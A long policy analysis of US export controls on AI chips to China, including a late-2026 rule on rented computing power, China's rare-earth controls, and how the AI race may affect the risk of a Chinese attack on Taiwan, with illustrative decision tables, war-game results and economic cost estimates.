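The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the main American chip controls on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later. It said its aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. The 2023 rules also stopped Chinese companies from ordering chips through overseas affiliates. Many of these companies began renting computing power from data centres abroad instead, especially in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

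BIS spent the last weeks of the Biden administration closing other routes. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) revised the controls on chips and chipmaking tools, including the provisions that cover goods made abroad with American technology. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out new checks for foundries and packaging companies. BIS also issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which would have required licences to export AI chips almost anywhere. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

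Policy on Nvidia's sales to China changed direction even more abruptly. The company had designed the H20 to stay just within the 2023 limits. The administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. That December Trump said he would also allow the H200, a much more powerful chip, in exchange for a 25% cut for the US government.

BIS filed a rule on rented computing power on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) describes the rule as covering remote access to "super intelligence (SI) chips", which here means AI chips. Unusually, the announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, takes this as a sign that the administration had been divided over whether to issue the rule.

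Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and it covers customers with offices outside China if their ultimate parent is Chinese. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips installed long ago, if the owner starts using them for such customers. Data centres already serving these Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

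The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to do the computation needed to train DeepSeek's R1. A developer could therefore still rent enough chips to train a model of that size, but not a current flagship. Renting 750 chips at each of several sites wouldn't help much, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

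Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted. American-owned companies there are largely exempt. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates. BIS exempted systems that recommend products or posts, so Chinese shopping and social media companies can keep renting chips for that purpose.

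The rule may be open to a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power wasn't subject to its rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. WilmerHale points out that BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it thought it lacked that authority. The House of Representatives has passed the bill (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*), but it isn't yet law.

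### What smuggling and renting have been worth

The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggling and remote access roughly doubled the compute that Chinese AI companies had from domestic production and legal imports, according to the editorial in Hindustan Times. Remote access, or renting computing power, probably contributed more than smuggling. Amodei's doubt that smugglers could hide enough chips doesn't apply to renting, because a company that rents doesn't need to hide any. The two methods can overlap. Tang reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

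If the estimate is right and China lost both sources, its compute would halve. By the rough conversion above, that would add about three months to the American lead. The new rule affects only the rented part. If renting supplied two-thirds of the extra compute, losing all rented compute would cut the total by a third and add about two months to the lead. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) thinks Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, which would be consistent with a two-month increase. BIS will probably grant some licences, and some customers will conceal who they are, so the effect could be smaller.

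Individual companies could suffer much more than the average. Moonshot prefers to rent its compute overseas. It usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need a year or more if it loses access to overseas compute completely, according to a person familiar with its operations cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its newest model would then be six months old on average, instead of three. The same source said computing capacity in China couldn't make up for the loss. Moonshot has been looking for more compute in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

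The delays have other causes besides chip controls. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the model was already behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

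Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, in which developers refine a model for particular tasks, so it slows updates first. Losing rented chips mainly affects pretraining, the much larger job of building a model's basic abilities, so it delays the next generation of models.

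Each measure is also less effective without the other. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that wider use of distillation could undercut the chip controls, since Chinese developers can draw on what their rivals have already built. They then need less of the computing power that the controls restrict.

### Why Huawei can't fill the gap yet

China could escape much of this pressure by making its own chips. Huawei designs AI chips nearly as good as Nvidia's H100, but the AI Futures Project reported in 2025 that Huawei still depended on TSMC for wafers, the silicon discs on which fabs print many chips at once. American rules forbid TSMC from supplying Huawei. The Chinese alternative is SMIC, the country's leading foundry.

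SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older equipment. Every extra pass takes time and can ruin chips. SMIC's yield (the share of chips on each wafer that work) is therefore lower than TSMC's, and its working chips perform worse.

Huawei can compensate by using more silicon. Its CloudMatrix 384 system needed around twice the wafer area and twice the memory area to match the performance of Nvidia's equivalent, even though it used TSMC's wafers and Samsung's memory. If SMIC's yield were also half of TSMC's, China would need four wafers to get the computing power that Nvidia gets from one.

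Aschenbrenner claims that China's 7-nanometre process is good enough, and he calculated that China could afford the extra cost. It probably could, but it would also need several times as many wafers, and it can't quickly buy the plants and machines to produce them. Anthropic's very low estimate of Huawei's production suggests that output is a bigger problem than money.

American rules also restrict China's supply of high-bandwidth memory. China's main memory maker, CXMT, got started with the help of former Samsung employees. South Korean authorities found that they had left in 2016 with notebooks full of hand-copied production methods, according to Hindustan Times. Recruiting experienced engineers can save years of trial and error, but China still lacks a commercially viable EUV machine, and the industry thinks one is more than ten years away. The AI Futures Project expected China to make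 significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if America enforced its controls poorly. Strict controls on tools and components might delay independence until the late 2030s.

But China doesn't need to match TSMC to train useful models on its own chips. DeepSeek says it will pretrain its next model on domestic chips, and Zhipu has also been working with Huawei. Paul Triolo, now at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. These runs need thousands of chips to work together for weeks, so a slower system that keeps running may be better than a faster one with frequent faults.

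### Do the controls help China in the long run?

The usual objection to chip controls is that they force China to become self-sufficient. A column in Hindustan Times argues that letting Chinese developers use American chips in overseas data centres was a sensible policy rather than a loophole, because it took business away from Chinese chipmakers and gave the United States a chance to watch what Chinese companies were doing.

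Some Chinese companies are already responding as the objection predicts. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors they expect Chinese developers to rely more on domestic chips, and a Chinese technology researcher told The Straits Times that the restrictions could be "an accelerator" for them. Chan expects the American lead to grow in the near term but thinks China's AI industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

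The objection is weaker for manufacturing than for software. Chinese chipmakers already can't meet the demand for training compute, so more customers won't immediately lead to more chips. Higher profits may pay for new plants, but SMIC would still lack EUV machines. Software can improve sooner, because each developer that moves to Huawei's chips has a reason to fix the faults it finds, and later developers benefit from those fixes. It's also hard to know how much of China's effort is due to the controls, because China wants to develop every part of AI, from chips to applications, as Chan told Congress in April.

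Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on timing. Suppose loose controls would leave Chinese developers with 10 units of compute this year, growing by 40% annually, while strict ones would cut this to five but raise the growth rate to 60%. China would have less compute under strict controls for about five years, then more. If strict controls raised growth to 80%, it would be better off in under three years. (All of these numbers are invented.)

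People who expect superintelligence by 2028 therefore have good reason to support strict controls, even if the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. The AI Futures Project takes this view, but it concedes that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s. People who expect slower progress should take the objection more seriously, as should anyone who thinks that cutting China off from TSMC gives it more reason to attack Taiwan.

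The controls also do little to stop China from putting AI into factories and services, which makes up most of its published plans. A Chinese education technology executive told The Straits Times that the controls have had minimal effect on companies that build applications, because few train their own models and those that do don't need the best chips. This suits anyone who wants to slow frontier AI without harming the wider Chinese economy, but would disappoint officials who hope the controls will stop Chinese AI from spreading around the world.

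The editorial in Hindustan Times suggests two compromises between open sales and a complete ban. China could buy chips at least two generations old, and approved data centres could serve Chinese customers if the provider can switch off their access. Chinese companies would then have less reason to move to Huawei, and Washington would keep its leverage. But the companies would know they could be cut off, and the reversals over the H20 and H200 have given them little reason to depend on American permission.

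### Rare earths

China also has export controls, on a group of 17 metals called rare earths. It refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's supply. The metals are used in the powerful magnets in electric motors and precision machinery, including chipmaking equipment. They aren't especially scarce, but refining them is polluting work that other countries were willing to leave to China, and new refineries take years to build.

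In October 2025 Beijing announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny of uses in advanced chips. Beijing had copied the American method of regulating goods made in other countries. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. By agreeing to suspend the new rules, China won a concession on technology, because the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export controls to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms.

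The threat would be harder to use repeatedly. A cut-off would hurt manufacturers in Europe and Japan as well as the United States, and would encourage all of them to pay for refineries outside China, much as American controls encourage China to build fabs. Companies with stockpiles could keep working for a while. But rare earths make up such a small part of a machine's cost that few buyers would have had much reason to prepare, and a missing magnet can stop production of a machine worth millions.

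Chip controls remained unresolved when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, three days after BIS filed its new rule. Miller, in *The chip war's next battleground*, notes that the summit ended without an extension of the Busan truce and expects AI supply chains to become the main area of conflict. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the truce expires on 10 January 2027. The two leaders are due to meet again before then, in Miami in December. Overseas data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to obtain licences. BIS will decide those case by case, so Washington could approve more of them in return for a longer truce on rare earths.

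## Does the AI race make an attack on Taiwan more likely?

Until October 2022, American and Chinese companies could both buy the best AI chips from TSMC's plants, so both countries had good reason to want those plants to keep running. Since the United States imposed export controls that month, China has received far fewer of these chips, while American developers need more every year. A war that stopped production would now hurt American AI much more than Chinese AI, and some analysts fear that Beijing could see this as a reason to attack.

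### The silicon shield and the chip controls

Taiwan's leaders have sometimes claimed that their chip industry protects the island. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, explains the two parts of this "silicon shield" argument. China would hesitate to attack because it needs Taiwanese chips, and the United States would probably defend Taiwan because it needs them too.

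*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that export controls are making Taiwan's chip industry less of a deterrent to China. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, China would lose less than it once would have, because it already gets few of their best chips. The United States would lose the source of most of its advantage in compute. Beijing might therefore hope that an attack would both achieve unification and let China catch up in AI.

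They don't claim that China's leaders think this way now. They worry that if Beijing decided that the United States was close to a breakthrough and that China couldn't catch up, it might look for ways to slow American AI, as Washington has tried to slow China's. They see China's restrictions on rare earths as a sign that it is increasingly willing to escalate.

China still has something to lose if TSMC's fabs are destroyed, because TSMC makes the American chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. But if November's rule on rented computing power works as intended, China will have less reason to care whether the fabs survive. That drawback has to be weighed against the months the rule would add to the American lead.

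### When AI would change Beijing's decision

Suppose that Beijing attacks only if

*pU* + *A* > *C*

Here *U* is the value China puts on unification, *p* is the chance that an attack achieves it, *A* is the expected gain from slowing American AI, and *C* is the expected harm from an attack, including casualties, sanctions, the risk of war with the United States and the loss of Taiwanese chips. No government decides by formula, but the rule shows what would have to be true for AI to affect the decision.

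The numbers in the table are invented. Unification is normally worth 100 points, and an attack has a 50% chance of achieving it. The chip controls reduce China's expected losses from 90 to 80, because it has fewer chips to lose. In a political crisis, Beijing thinks it will lose Taiwan for good unless it acts, so the value of unification rises to 150.

| Situation | Expected gain from unification | Gain from slowing American AI | Expected cost | Result |
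|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls, AI seen as unimportant | 50 | 0 | 90 | −40 |
| After the controls, AI seen as useful | 50 | 10 | 80 | −20 |
| After the controls, AI seen as decisive | 50 | 40 | 80 | +10 |
| Political crisis, AI seen as unimportant | 75 | 0 | 80 | −5 |
| Political crisis, AI seen as useful | 75 | 10 | 80 | +5 |

Without a crisis, the AI gain would have to exceed 30 points, nearly a third of the value of unification, to change the decision. China's leaders would probably have to believe that superintelligence was near and decisive. In the crisis, a gain of just over 5 points would be enough, so they would only have to think that AI was fairly important. The AI race therefore seems more likely to add to the reasons for war in a crisis over Taiwan's status than to cause a war by itself.

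An attack could also slow American AI without achieving unification, since even a failed invasion might wreck the fabs. But that would do little to make up for losing a war. With a 10% chance of success, the expected value of attacking would be 10 + 40 − 80, or −30, even for a government that saw AI as decisive.

American dependence on Taiwan also raises China's expected losses from an attack, because it gives Washington more reason to fight. Suppose 50 of the 80 points of expected losses come from a 50% chance of American intervention, in which China would lose 100 points. If AI makes Taiwan so valuable to the United States that Beijing raises its estimate of this chance to 65%, the total expected losses rise to 95. The result when AI is useful then falls from −20 to −35, which is worse for Beijing than if AI didn't matter to either country (−30). Even when AI is decisive, the result falls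 from +10 to −5.

The AI race could therefore make Taiwan safer if Beijing believes that America's dependence on Taiwan will lead it to protect the island. Trump has given Beijing reason to doubt this by treating arms sales to Taiwan as something to bargain with.

### Whether Beijing would hurry or wait

An attack on Taiwan will do less damage to American AI as TSMC's plants in Arizona take on more production. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought in 2025 that the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. They suggest that China may see a shrinking window to act. The period before 2030 also includes a Communist Party congress in late 2027, which may be Xi's last as leader, and presidential elections in Taiwan and the United States in 2028.

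The United States may depend on Taiwan's chip industry long after 2030. In June 2026 David Feith, a former White House official, dismissed rumours that it would stop needing Taiwan within 18 months (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). Wafers made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, and Feith expects the United States to remain heavily dependent for many years. This dependence is bad for American supply, but it gives Beijing less reason to attack soon.

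Beijing also has to compare attacking now with attacking later. Suppose the Arizona plants halve the AI gain from 40 to 20 by 2030, while better armed forces raise China's chance of success from 50% to 70%. An attack in 2030 would then give 70 + 20 − 80, or +10, the same as an attack today. If AI were merely useful, its gain would fall from 10 to 5, and the result would improve from −20 to −5. The falling AI gain creates pressure to attack early only if it falls faster than China's military prospects improve.

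This would change if superintelligence seemed very near, because the United States might already have it by 2030. But if it really were that near, an attack might come too late to matter, as in *AI 2027*.

In the newsletter article *Flipping the Script*, Doomberg (2026) predicts the opposite timing, with Beijing waiting until Chinese AI has caught up. China would then no longer need TSMC's fabs and could use them as leverage over Washington. The most dangerous years would be those in which the United States still depended on TSMC but China didn't. China could end its dependence by learning to make its own advanced chips, which the AI Futures Project doesn't expect before the early 2030s. American export controls could end it sooner by leaving China with little access to TSMC's chips to lose.

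### Politics, and the trouble with capturing a fab

Many specialists think AI plays only a small part in Beijing's thinking about Taiwan. Brookings (2026) says the issue has always been mainly about sovereignty and the Communist Party's legitimacy. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that China wanted Taiwan long before modern AI existed, and would want it even if the island had no economic value. The Council also thinks the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing.

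As evidence, it cites a proposal before Chinese regulators to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries, including TSMC. A government that planned to seize Taiwan's fabs for its AI industry would have little reason to make that industry stop using them. But the proposal is consistent with the fear that China might attack to deprive the United States of chips, since China would lose less by destroying TSMC if its own companies used it less.

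Powers-Riggs and Bresnick agree that politics will matter most. They also give reasons for Xi to avoid the risk in the near future, including a weak economy, doubts about his armed forces and the possibility that Beijing thinks predictions of AGI are overblown. They therefore disagree with the sceptics mainly about whether AI could tip a decision that was already close for other reasons.

The case for capturing the fabs is much weaker. Some Americans have feared that China could jump ahead by taking over TSMC, and in 2022 a Chinese economist said that if China faced sanctions like those on Russia, it must seize the company. Defense Priorities, a think tank, calls the fabs "a hollow prize" because fighting could damage them, an occupier would struggle to keep the engineers, and even undamaged plants would need machines, parts and materials that the United States and its allies could withhold.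 Its evidence dates from 2022 and earlier, but ASML is still the only maker of EUV machines.

Defense Priorities doesn't think the chips would prevent a war either, because Beijing might accept enormous economic losses if it saw no other way to achieve unification. In its view, chips have little effect on Beijing's decision. But it treats the loss of chip supplies as a side effect of war and doesn't consider that China might want to stop the supply to slow American AI, a possibility that now worries Powers-Riggs and Bresnick.

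The think tank also warns that American military build-ups could convince Beijing that its chances were getting worse, and so cause the war they were meant to prevent. It recommends easing tensions while the United States finds other sources of chips. But finding other sources could also give Beijing a reason to attack sooner. Once the United States had them, China would have little to gain in AI by attacking Taiwan, though the United States would also have one less reason to defend it.

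### Taipei's case for protection

Taiwan's government presents American dependence on the island as a reason to support it. In "America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan", published in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 November 2026, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung argues that AI competition covers energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, and that the United States needs Taiwan to stay ahead of China in all five. The Taiwanese news site UDN summarised the article at length in *投書國際期刊！林佳龍直指美國「AI雄心」有賴台灣*.

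Lin was also responding to some American policymakers who blame Taiwan for the decline of chipmaking in the United States. He argues that Taiwan's factories left American companies free to concentrate on designing chips, and that the two countries' industries depend on each other. The growing American trade deficit with Taiwan doesn't help his case. It exceeded $147.6 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán es "indispensable" para las ambiciones de EE.UU. en IA* (2026).

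Lin supports some production in the United States and cites TSMC's promise to invest $265 billion in Arizona. But he argues that even a large expansion there would meet only a small part of American demand for AI hardware. He also expects American plants to keep relying on Taiwan's engineers and suppliers, according to an account of the article by Digi24, a Romanian news site. If so, Taiwan can help build the plants without making itself dispensable. Lin has an obvious interest in saying this, but Feith's comments on packaging support his view of the next few years.

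In August a public relations firm working for Taiwan's office in Washington had offered *Foreign Affairs* an earlier draft, which called the two countries "symbiotic partners, not competitors" (Lin, 2026, in *The future of AI*). The published title put American dependence first.

In UDN's account, Lin doesn't ask the United States to promise to fight. American writers have been more direct. The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) argues that a country determined to win the AI race can't let its main rival control the industry the race depends on. Before the current AI boom, The Atlantic's *The U.S. Has a Microchip Problem. Safeguarding Taiwan Is the Solution* (2022) made a similar case about chips in general, arguing that American factories would take decades to replace Taiwan's.

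Explaining to Washington how much it would lose without Taiwan also shows Beijing how much damage an attack could do. Under the decision rule, Lin's argument makes Taiwan safer only if it raises Beijing's expected losses from an attack more than its expected gains. That requires Beijing to believe that the United States would respond to an attack because it depends on Taiwan. A commitment based only on chips would also weaken as production moved out of Taiwan, although Americans have other reasons to support Taiwan, including its location and its democracy.

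Some Taiwanese officials put more weight on defence. Lin Fei-fan, a senior official at Taiwan's National Security Council, argued in October 2025 that investments in resilience could deter Beijing, according to the Taipei Times. Feith thinks Taiwan still spends too little on defence, particularly on drones and other weapons suited to a smaller force. Defense Priorities suspects that faith in the silicon shield contributed to low military spending in the past. Military spending protects Taiwan better than chips do in one respect, because it makes an attack harder without giving China anything to gain from one.

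### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

An attack on Taiwan could begin with a quarantine or a blockade rather than an invasion. In a quarantine, China would use its coastguard and customs officers to control traffic to the island and describe this as law enforcement. In a blockade, its armed forces would close Taiwan's ports and airspace, which is an act of war. In an invasion, they would land troops and try to take control of the island.

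Doomberg quotes a scenario by Eyck Freymann, published in *Foreign Affairs*, in which China tightens its control over Taiwan in small steps, none serious enough to start a war. AI chips continue to reach the United States, so the president would have to escalate a crisis before American companies had lost anything. Meanwhile China stops Taiwan from importing weapons and gains the ability to cut off the chips later. Washington could disable the fabs to keep them out of Chinese hands, but Freymann thinks this would cause a financial panic.

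AI could affect a decision to impose a quarantine more easily than a decision to invade. Suppose a quarantine has only a 10% chance of leading to unification and expected losses of 15 points. Without AI, its expected value is −5. If the power to interrupt American chip supplies is worth 10 points, that rises to +5. Adding the same 10 points to an invasion would still leave it at −20. China could also abandon a quarantine if the response was stronger than it expected, but it couldn't easily withdraw an invasion force.

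The lines between a quarantine, a blockade and an invasion are not firm. If China used a quarantine to hold back AI chips, Washington might treat it as a blockade. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, argues that China's frequent exercises around the island could also allow its forces to move quickly from a drill to a full blockade. The essay notes that China is building special landing barges and practising with civilian ferries, but an invasion would be harder to disguise because China would also have to gather a very large force near the coast.

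### What US intelligence and forecasters expect

For several years, American discussion of an invasion centred on 2027. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, told Congress that China could try to take Taiwan within six years. American officials believe that Xi told his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, the centenary of their founding, though China has never confirmed this. People often mistook this reported order to prepare for a plan to attack.

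The latest public assessment by the US intelligence agencies is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which draws on information up to 14 March. The agencies judged that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification, according to The Straits Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*. They think Beijing would prefer not to use force. The agencies made no such definite judgement in their 2024 and 2025 assessments, according to Fox News' *US intel softens on China threat*.

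The agencies also think Chinese officials recognise that an invasion would be extremely difficult and could easily fail, especially if the United States intervened. The Standard's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026) lists factors the agencies expect Beijing to consider, including its military readiness, Taiwan's politics and whether Washington would intervene. The list doesn't mention AI, which is some evidence that the agencies don't see chips as a main motive, though AI could still affect American willingness to intervene.

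More recent American thinking is known only from anonymous sources. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), published in The Straits Times on 1 October, reported that US officials increasingly doubted there would be an invasion before 2028. Its sources, two current officials, one former official and another person familiar with the matter, said Xi's anti-corruption campaign had delayed military preparations. Investigations and expulsions have left only two active members, including Xi, on a military commission that used to have seven.

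Beijing also wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 presidential election. According to the same sources, some Chinese officials hope for a government more open to unification, and the danger could grow if the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) wins again, particularly if Lai is re-elected. Recent local elections did not clearly indicate who will win, as the DPP made large gains but failed to defeat KMT incumbents in key cities, according to Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*.

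Brent Sadler of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, told Fox News that China's growing capabilities are a better guide than its intentions, which can change almost instantly. This is a fair warning about long-term forecasts. But capabilities also limit what China can do, whatever it intends, and one of the officials quoted in October thought it still lacked far too much of what it would need for the most difficult military operation since the Normandy landings.

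Prediction markets have given higher odds than the officials' comments suggest. The essay on war timelines, written before mid-June 2026, reports that Manifold gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Its author thought 22% was probably a bit high and had bet against it. These markets probably exclude quarantines and blockades, and other markets gave higher odds of a more limited conflict.

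Manifold's two figures imply about a 19% chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029 if none occurs by the end of 2027. Someone who accepts that estimate but shares the officials' view, and so gives only a 5% chance through 2027, would put the total chance before 2030 at about 23%. These figures don't show how much of the danger comes from AI. To work that out, forecasters would have to estimate the chance of war with and without an AI race, and comparing the two would be difficult even after a war had started.

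### A war that starts for other reasons

Most AI forecasts that include a conflict over Taiwan, such as Dean's slow scenario, assume the conflict would be about AI. The essay on war timelines argues that a war could easily start before either government takes AGI seriously. Such an early war was unlikely when many forecasters expected AI to take off in 2027. Some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* now give median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s, so there are several more years in which China could attack for its own political reasons.

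Such a war would almost certainly slow AI by interrupting the supply of compute. If a forecaster sees a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2032 without a war and a 20% chance with one, a 23% chance of war before 2030 should bring the overall forecast to about 43%. Using Manifold's 37% chance of war should bring it to about 39%. The adjustment is moderate, but according to the essay, forecasters seldom make it or even mention that they have left war out.

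A war could also change which country leads in AI. The essay's author is unsure which would come out ahead, because the United States would lose Taiwanese chips but would probably also stop selling AI chips to China and crack down harder on smuggling. A settlement could matter as much as the fighting, because Washington might loosen its export controls or let China use technology from TSMC or ASML to end a blockade. American leaders who didn't expect superintelligence might consider this a minor concession, or even welcome the extra sales.

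The war would be more dangerous if the two governments began to take AGI seriously while fighting it. As they would already be enemies, they would have little reason not to attack each other's fabs and data centres. The author expects secret AI projects, very little safety research and almost no chance of an agreement. But if the sabotage on both sides were severe enough, it might delay AGI by years.

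## What losing Taiwan's chip plants would do to each side

A war could shut down Taiwan's chip plants even if no bomb hit them. The damage to AI would then depend on how long they stayed shut, what plants elsewhere could make in the meantime, and how many chips each country already had.

### How a fab stops

A fab puts each silicon wafer through hundreds of precise steps. It needs imported machines and chemicals, steady electricity, clean water and engineers who know the process, and a shortage of any of these can halt production. Yadav and Reason, who studied Taiwan's wartime options for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, note that ASML's lithography machines might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them. Bloomberg Economics (2026) suggests that engineers might be reluctant to work during a siege, and that Chinese cyberattacks could cut off the utilities that fabs rely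 on.

Electricity is probably Taiwan's weakest point. The island imports about 98% of its energy, according to *Power Under Pressure* (2025), a transcript from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank. Gas and coal generated 78% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, and gas alone 47%, according to Domino Theory's *How Long Taiwan Can Keep Its Lights On*. Taiwan keeps several weeks' supply of coal but only about ten days' of gas.

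Materials would be less of a problem at first. Cancian points out in *Lights Out?* (2025) that chipmaking materials are neither heavy nor bulky, so aircraft could bring them in and take finished chips out. This would work only if China let the planes through. Civilian aircraft would also need special permission to carry some of the hazardous gases and chemicals.

Taiwan could also disable its own fabs to keep them from China. Yadav and Reason doubt that threatening to demolish them would deter Beijing, which wants the island for political reasons, and they warn that carrying out the threat could damage Taiwanese morale. They find it more believable that Taiwan would quietly sabotage a few essential machines as a last resort. A former head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau seemed to have this in mind when he said a captured hen wouldn't lay "golden eggs".

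They are less sure than Defense Priorities that the outside world would keep a captured TSMC short of supplies, because sanctions would hurt the countries imposing them and might not last. But they don't expect TSMC to stay at the cutting edge indefinitely under occupation without new ASML machines. China might therefore get some years of useful production if it captured the plants undamaged and kept their engineers.

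### War games of an invasion and a blockade

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has run war games of both an invasion and a blockade of Taiwan. CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) describes 24 simulations of a Chinese landing. American, Taiwanese and Japanese forces defeated the landing in most runs, but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of people. In the base scenario, China lost 138 ships and 155 combat aircraft, while the United States lost 17 ships and 270 aircraft, according to Responsible Statecraft (2023).

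Even after a successful defence, Taiwan was left with a ruined economy and no electricity or basic services. The United States could therefore lose the chips it needed from Taiwan even if it won the war.

The blockade games, from 2025, were set in 2028. China had four levels of force: having its coastguard board merchant ships, using submarines and mines, attacking shipping openly, or beginning a wider war. Taiwan and the United States had four levels of response. The researchers played 21 games with the levels fixed, simulating 20 weeks one week at a time. Outside experts played another five in which they could escalate as they liked. Models then calculated how much cargo reached Taiwan and how this affected its electricity and industry.

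In war games where China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out of the fighting, China sank 40% of the ships heading for Taiwan. American convoys usually kept the island supplied, though often with heavy losses. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) describes one such game, in which Taiwan's electricity fell to 35% of normal before recovering fully by week 20, and the coalition lost over a hundred merchant ships. Two of the five free-play games ended with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

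In the models, chipmakers get priority for electricity until the shortage threatens people's health and safety. If total supply falls to 40% of normal, chip and electronics plants still get 56% of their usual electricity. At 20%, they get only 8%, and nearly all production stops. Assuming a steady decline between these two points, the plants would have had about 44% of their usual electricity at the worst moment of the convoy game.

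In a separate calculation, CSIS assumed that nothing got through. Coal then ran out and electricity fell to 20% in the ninth week, so some chipmaking might continue for about two months. With better preparation, including larger fuel stocks, electricity was still at 80% in the eighth week.

Chipmaking lasts this long in the model partly because the researchers gave it priority. A real government might supply homes and hospitals first. The model also includes power from Taiwan's last nuclear plant, which closed in May 2025, removing about 6% of the island's generating capacity.

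Bombing the grid would be much quicker. In Cancian's base case, each ton of bombs removes 8.2 megawatts of generating capacity and repair crews can restore 1,738 megawatts a week, so about 210 tons a week would cancel out the repairs. In a version with better-protected power plants and faster repairs, China would need about 850 tons a week. Spending on the grid could therefore give both chip production and households limited protection.

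A milder blockade could also affect the two countries very differently. In the boarding scenario, trade between Taiwan and China continues as usual, because those ships already comply with Chinese rules. Chinese factories need Taiwanese chips for cars and appliances worth far more than the chips. China might therefore keep receiving ordinary chips while the United States lost its AI chips. Taiwan could refuse to sell to a country blockading it, but it would badly need the trade.

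### The cost to the world economy

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year. Vision of Humanity, a website that publishes research on peace and conflict, puts the first-year cost of a blockade at $2.7 trillion. The table compares the estimated changes in economic output.

| | War, Bloomberg Economics | Blockade, Bloomberg Economics | Blockade, Vision of Humanity |
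|---|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% | −2.8% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% | −7% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% | Not given |
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% | Nearly −40% |

Bloomberg Economics' estimate of the world's loss from a blockade is nearly twice the other estimate, but its estimate of Taiwan's loss is less than a third as large. Its high world figure comes largely from assuming that industries can't work around missing chips, so that a 60% fall in the supply of advanced chips cuts production of smartphones and similar devices by 60%. This assumption is reasonable for the first few months, since a single missing chip can hold up a finished car, but manufacturers would probably find substitutes for some chips over a year.

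Besides the loss of chips, the war estimate assumes that all trade between the United States and China stops, fighting disrupts ports across East Asia and financial markets panic. It leaves out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals and any further collapse in AI investment, either of which would increase American losses. In an extreme case where every chip-dependent industry stopped, the world would lose over 15% of its output. Collins and Erickson (2024) similarly warn in *Annexation of Taiwan* that the loss could match or exceed that of the Second World War.

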